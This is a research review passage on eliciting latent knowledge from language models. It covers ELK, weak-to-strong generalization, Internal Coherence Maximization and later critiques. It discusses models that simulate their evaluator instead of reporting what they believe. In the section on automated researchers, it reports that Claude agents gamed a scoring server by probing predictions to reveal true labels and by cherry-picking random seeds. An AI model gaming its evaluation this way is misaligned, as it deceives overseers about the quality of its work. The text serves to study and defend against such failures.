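Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, because a human simulator ignores most of that state. However, a reporter can vary its answers without being any more honest by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would consider possible.

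Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the problem into mathematics. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the model itself considers most probable. An answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if

$$\Pr\nolimits_{M}(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_{M}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every other answer }\hat y,$$

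where $M$ is the model's picture of the world and $o$ is what it observes. They consider training that rewards answers matching an evaluator's best guess, and prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the model can learn their pattern, every fully capable model that results will simulate the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, because it earns the same reward as an honest model.

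One example is a model that labels computer code as correct or faulty. An engineer may label code perfectly when they can follow it. Those labels fit a model that predicts whether the code works just as well as one that predicts the engineer's verdict. The two models would give different labels to code whose faults the engineer would miss.

The second result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies to training methods that do not favour one equally capable model over another, but real training tends to find some solutions more easily than others, and the honest one may be easier to find. The result also rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so a method could still usually produce honest models. Finally, it covers feedback on a model's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

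### Weak supervisors and strong students

Experiments can show how far strong models actually copy their supervisors' mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to run them without a superhuman model, by putting a small model in the place of the human supervisor. For each task, they did the following:

1. They trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes.
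2. They trained a much larger model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on true labels, to find the ceiling on what it could do.

The larger model could simply have learned to copy the mistakes. The researchers hoped that it already understood the task from pretraining, so that the labels only had to indicate which task to do. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

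$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong score}-\text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak score}}$$

If the small model scores 60, the larger model trained on its labels scores 75, and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is $15/30=50\%$. A model that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

The larger models consistently did better than their supervisors, but by very different margins:

| Task | Plain training on weak labels | Best improvement |
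|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, including some on ethics | GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap to a GPT-2-level supervisor | An added reward for confident predictions raised this to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Mixed results | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Poor results | Extra training on the text without labels |

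*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), which covers the same three kinds of task, reports that the PGR for predicting preferences rarely exceeds 20%. In chess, the PGR falls as the student grows and the supervisor stays the same, which is discouraging for anyone who expects the gap between models and people to widen. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several ways to improve on plain training, and only a version of the confidence reward showed possible signs of helping consistently.

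Of the three tasks, predicting preferences, which is what a reward model does, is the closest to judgment. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

All of these percentages depend on true labels. Researchers train on them to get the ceiling and use them to score the supervisor and the student. On a strategic question that nobody can answer better than the model, they couldn't compute any of the three numbers in the formula.

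Researchers could still count how often the student disagrees with its supervisor, but this would tell them very little about the student's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the student gives a different answer on 25% of them. The student's accuracy is 85% if every disagreement corrects a mistake, but 35% if every disagreement replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Without true labels, researchers couldn't distinguish these cases, and they wouldn't know the supervisor's accuracy either.

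Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their setting may be too easy in two ways. Their large models had probably learned little about how small models err, whereas a future model will have learned a great deal about human errors and can copy them more readily. Their models' pretraining data also included examples of people doing these tasks well. Better-than-human judgment would appear in such data much less directly, if at all, so it may be harder to elicit.

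### Labels that fit together

If a supervisor's labels introduce errors, developers can try to do without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a base model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fit together best according to the model. It scores a set of labels $D$ by

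$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\,D_{-i})-I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ on claim $x_i$ from all the other labels, $D_{-i}$. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labels that make two different answers to the same problem correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, a search could score well by calling every claim true. The search runs as follows:

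1. The program gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, shows the model the labelled ones as examples and takes the label that the model finds most likely.
3. It resolves any contradictions this creates, changing earlier labels if that gives a better score.
4. It keeps the result if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has fallen, it sometimes keeps the result anyway, so as not to get stuck. By the published formula, a drop of 5 survives about 61% of the time at the start and about 1% of the time after 2,560 rounds.
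5. After many rounds, the developers fine-tune the model on the finished labels or show them to it as examples.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair concerns whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Logic requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true. The model's concept of harm links honesty with correct code, so judging both of them more harmless gets the highest score.

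Using Llama 3 base models, they compared ICM's labels with labels from outside:

| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising correct solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% (true labels) | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% (true labels) | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% (one person's label per item) | 68.0% |
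| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (true labels) | 79.7% |

The third row is less impressive than it looks because the test counted the majority view of four people as correct. ICM came closer to that consensus than one person's labels did, but it did not surpass it.

The blog task, guessing a blogger's gender, is the closest example here of eliciting better-than-human judgment. The researchers chose it to study elicitation, not to get better at guessing gender. Five people were right 60% of the time, and the model reached about 80% without any human labels. But the five people were hired annotators, and the researchers could check every answer because the bloggers had reported their gender.

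They also used the method at commercial scale, with 5,000 pairs of answers and the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, a chatbot trained this way matched one trained on Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both chatbots, so any quality it could not detect did not count in the comparison.

ICM fails if the right concept isn't already readily available to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than chance because the model's own idea of a good poem didn't involve the sun.

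ICM could fail more subtly on questions of strategy. If a model's clearest concept of a good plan is one that business experts would approve, labels based on that concept would be consistent and easy to predict from one another. ICM would select them and appear to have succeeded, even though a human simulator would produce the same labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this limit. It proves that such methods succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that generated the true answers. The method can therefore make a sound understanding more consistent, but it can't give the model an understanding it lacks. Anthropic also reports that ICM can't handle long inputs in practice, because the model has to see many examples at once. The papers for a single merger would probably be too long.

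### Critical tests in 2026

Simpler methods do nearly as well as ICM. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that a few examples with random labels close 53% to 93% of the performance gap between no examples and many correct ones. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so they must help by showing the model what kind of task it faces. Much of what these experiments elicit may therefore be an understanding of the format.

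The original prompts also ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. This may have made the unaided models look worse than they were. On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured scores of about 75% with no examples and 78% with many correct ones, which leaves very little room for an elicitation method to improve on the unaided model.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the task of choosing the better answer, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had finished 256 examples. They could see the peak because they had the true labels, but someone using ICM on questions without known answers wouldn't know when to stop.

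Their next study, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), tested a range of methods under harder conditions. Some of these methods train a model on easy questions in the hope that it will also do well on hard ones. The study did not test ICM, but it included a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges.

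One challenge was a distracting pattern that stands out to the model more than the truth. When the prompt for a math problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Another test was to label public statements, including some by politicians, as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

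Another challenge was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on an imbalanced set of examples. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75. It had learned from labelled comparisons of numbers, and it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Better-than-expert plans are presumably also rare among the plans people propose, so a method for finding them would face a similar imbalance.

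The challenge most relevant to ethics mixed mathematics with political claims about what people ought to do. The researchers wanted confident scores on the mathematics and scores near the middle on the political claims, which they regarded as having no definite answer. All the methods were about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics. A moral realist might dispute that scores on the political claims should be near the middle, but would still want a warning when the model has no good basis for its answer. A confidence score that is just as high outside mathematics can't provide that warning.

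Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of this kind can go unnoticed. They could measure every drop in accuracy because their questions had known answers. In real use, a method could sort business plans by how fashionable they sound, and its output would look just like that of a method that worked.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to three moral benchmarks to see whether base models can make moral judgments without human supervision. They note that true labels for moral questions are hard to construct because people follow different moral frameworks and have biases. As with other ethics datasets, a model wiser than the people who labelled the benchmark would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

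### Letting AI search for better methods

Weak-to-strong methods can improve quickly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude agents recovered 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model. The agents worked on preferences between chatbot answers, the kind of task on which the 2023 methods did worst. But the models were small, with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion.

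The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's unaided guesses, which were much weaker on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production data, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. The base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the faulty labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, since they asked only for the letter A or B.

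This project needed a verifier, so a remote server compared the agents' predictions with the true labels and returned the PGR, which the agents used to choose their next experiment. The agents also gamed the PGR. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the true label. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. On code, they sometimes ran the programs to see which worked instead of using either model.

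AI can therefore improve elicitation methods quickly wherever someone knows the answers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy, so the results could again be scored. Wen, Qiu and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would extend to problems that nobody can score. That depends on how well methods tuned on problems with known answers work on problems without them.

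### Substitutes for checking

Developers could tune an elicitation method in fields where the answers are known but hidden from the model, then apply it unchanged to strategy or ethics. They could tune it on forecasts that resolved after pretraining, unpublished experiments and old business decisions with a clear outcome. They would have reason to trust the method if it also worked in fields they hadn't used for tuning. This is Cotra's extrapolation again, and it is probably the best option.

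Success in many fields would be evidence that a method works, but weaker evidence than it seems. If a method works in ten out of ten fields, its true success rate could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence), and even that assumes the next field resembles the first ten. Strategy and ethics differ from those ten most importantly because they lack checkable answers, which people can use to correct mistakes in their thinking and writing. Where such answers exist, the most salient concept of a good answer is more likely to be a correct one. A method that only finds the most salient concept could therefore pass all ten tests and then return conventional opinion on strategy and ethics.

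*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another kind of extrapolation. Developers train a model on judgments labelled with the quality of the oversight that produced them, then ask it for the judgment an ideal evaluator would give. For a business plan, the labels might distinguish a five-minute reading, a day's study and a month's work by a team. If the model learns how judgments change as oversight improves, it may be able to continue the trend beyond the best oversight in its training data. But it may learn only how careful people write, and produce a longer and better-organised version of the team's opinion.

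Consistency tests don't require known correct answers. A model that gives a merger a 70% chance of success in one conversation and a 50% chance in another, on the same facts, is wrong at least once. More demanding tests can compare answers across rewordings, or check that a plan's chance of success isn't higher than the chance of a condition it depends on. These tests are easy to run and catch careless errors, but they can't catch a mistake the model makes consistently, and a good human simulator would be as coherent as the people it simulates.

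Consistency alone doesn't show that a pattern in a model's internal activity tracks the truth, as an older method called Contrast-Consistent Search illustrates. The method examines this activity when "yes" and "no" follow the same question, and searches for a pattern that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Any such pattern also meets this test with its direction reversed, so that every truth counts as a falsehood. Canavan and colleagues chose whichever direction gave better results, which required true labels. A few easy questions would normally be enough to choose the right direction, but they can't show that the pattern tracks the truth on hard questions.

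Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle distinguish what a model represents from what it outputs. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) gives an example from mathematics problems with no solution. An internal signal that the problem is unsolvable appears early in the model's reasoning and stays roughly level. A separate signal, for whether the model will say so, starts lower and overtakes it later. A tool that read the first signal could sometimes report something the model's answer leaves out.

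However, researchers use known answers to find and test such signals. They knew which of the mathematics problems were unsolvable. *MechELK* (2026) describes a tool for extracting hidden knowledge and tests it partly on models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly while retaining the right answers. The score is the share of extracted answers that are correct. Nobody has examples of known right and wrong answers about the best strategy for a company, so researchers can't use them to find the signal. A tool might find a signal for expert approval and label it "good strategy", and no example that experts could supply would reveal the error.

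These substitutes have different weaknesses, so using several together should help. If a method worked on hidden answers in many fields, and its advice on strategy was consistent and matched the model's internal signals, a manager would have some reason to give that advice extra weight. But the checks could still all miss the same error. If the model has learned a mistake that most of its sources shared, an honest report of its view will be coherent and match the internal signals even though it is wrong.

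### When elicitation matters most

How much depends on elicitation varies with two things, whether pretraining has given the model the judgment and whether anyone can build a check:

| | A check can be built | No check can be built |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the judgment | Training against the check can bring it out, and users can confirm it | Elicitation is the only route, and nobody can confirm that it worked |
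| The model lacks the judgment | Training against the check may teach it | Elicitation has nothing to find |

Elicitation matters most in the top right case, where the model has the judgment but no one can check it. The thesis places strategy and ethics there. Without a check, though, it is hard to show that the model has the judgment at all, because the best evidence that models have better-than-expert judgment comes from tests with known answers, such as predicting the results of neuroscience experiments.

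Many questions also mix parts that people can check with parts that they can't. Suppose a model advises against a merger because the other company's main supplier is close to bankruptcy, which the directors had overlooked. The directors can check the supplier's accounts within a week, even though they could never have scored the advice as a whole. It is therefore safer to ask a model for facts and reasons that people can look into than to ask for a verdict. Once everyone has confirmed the reasons, they still have to decide how to weigh them.

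The part that no one can check is larger in ethics. A moral anti-realist can at least think the answer over and reject it, but a realist who hopes to learn a moral truth that nobody yet accepts would have to trust the method that produced the answer.
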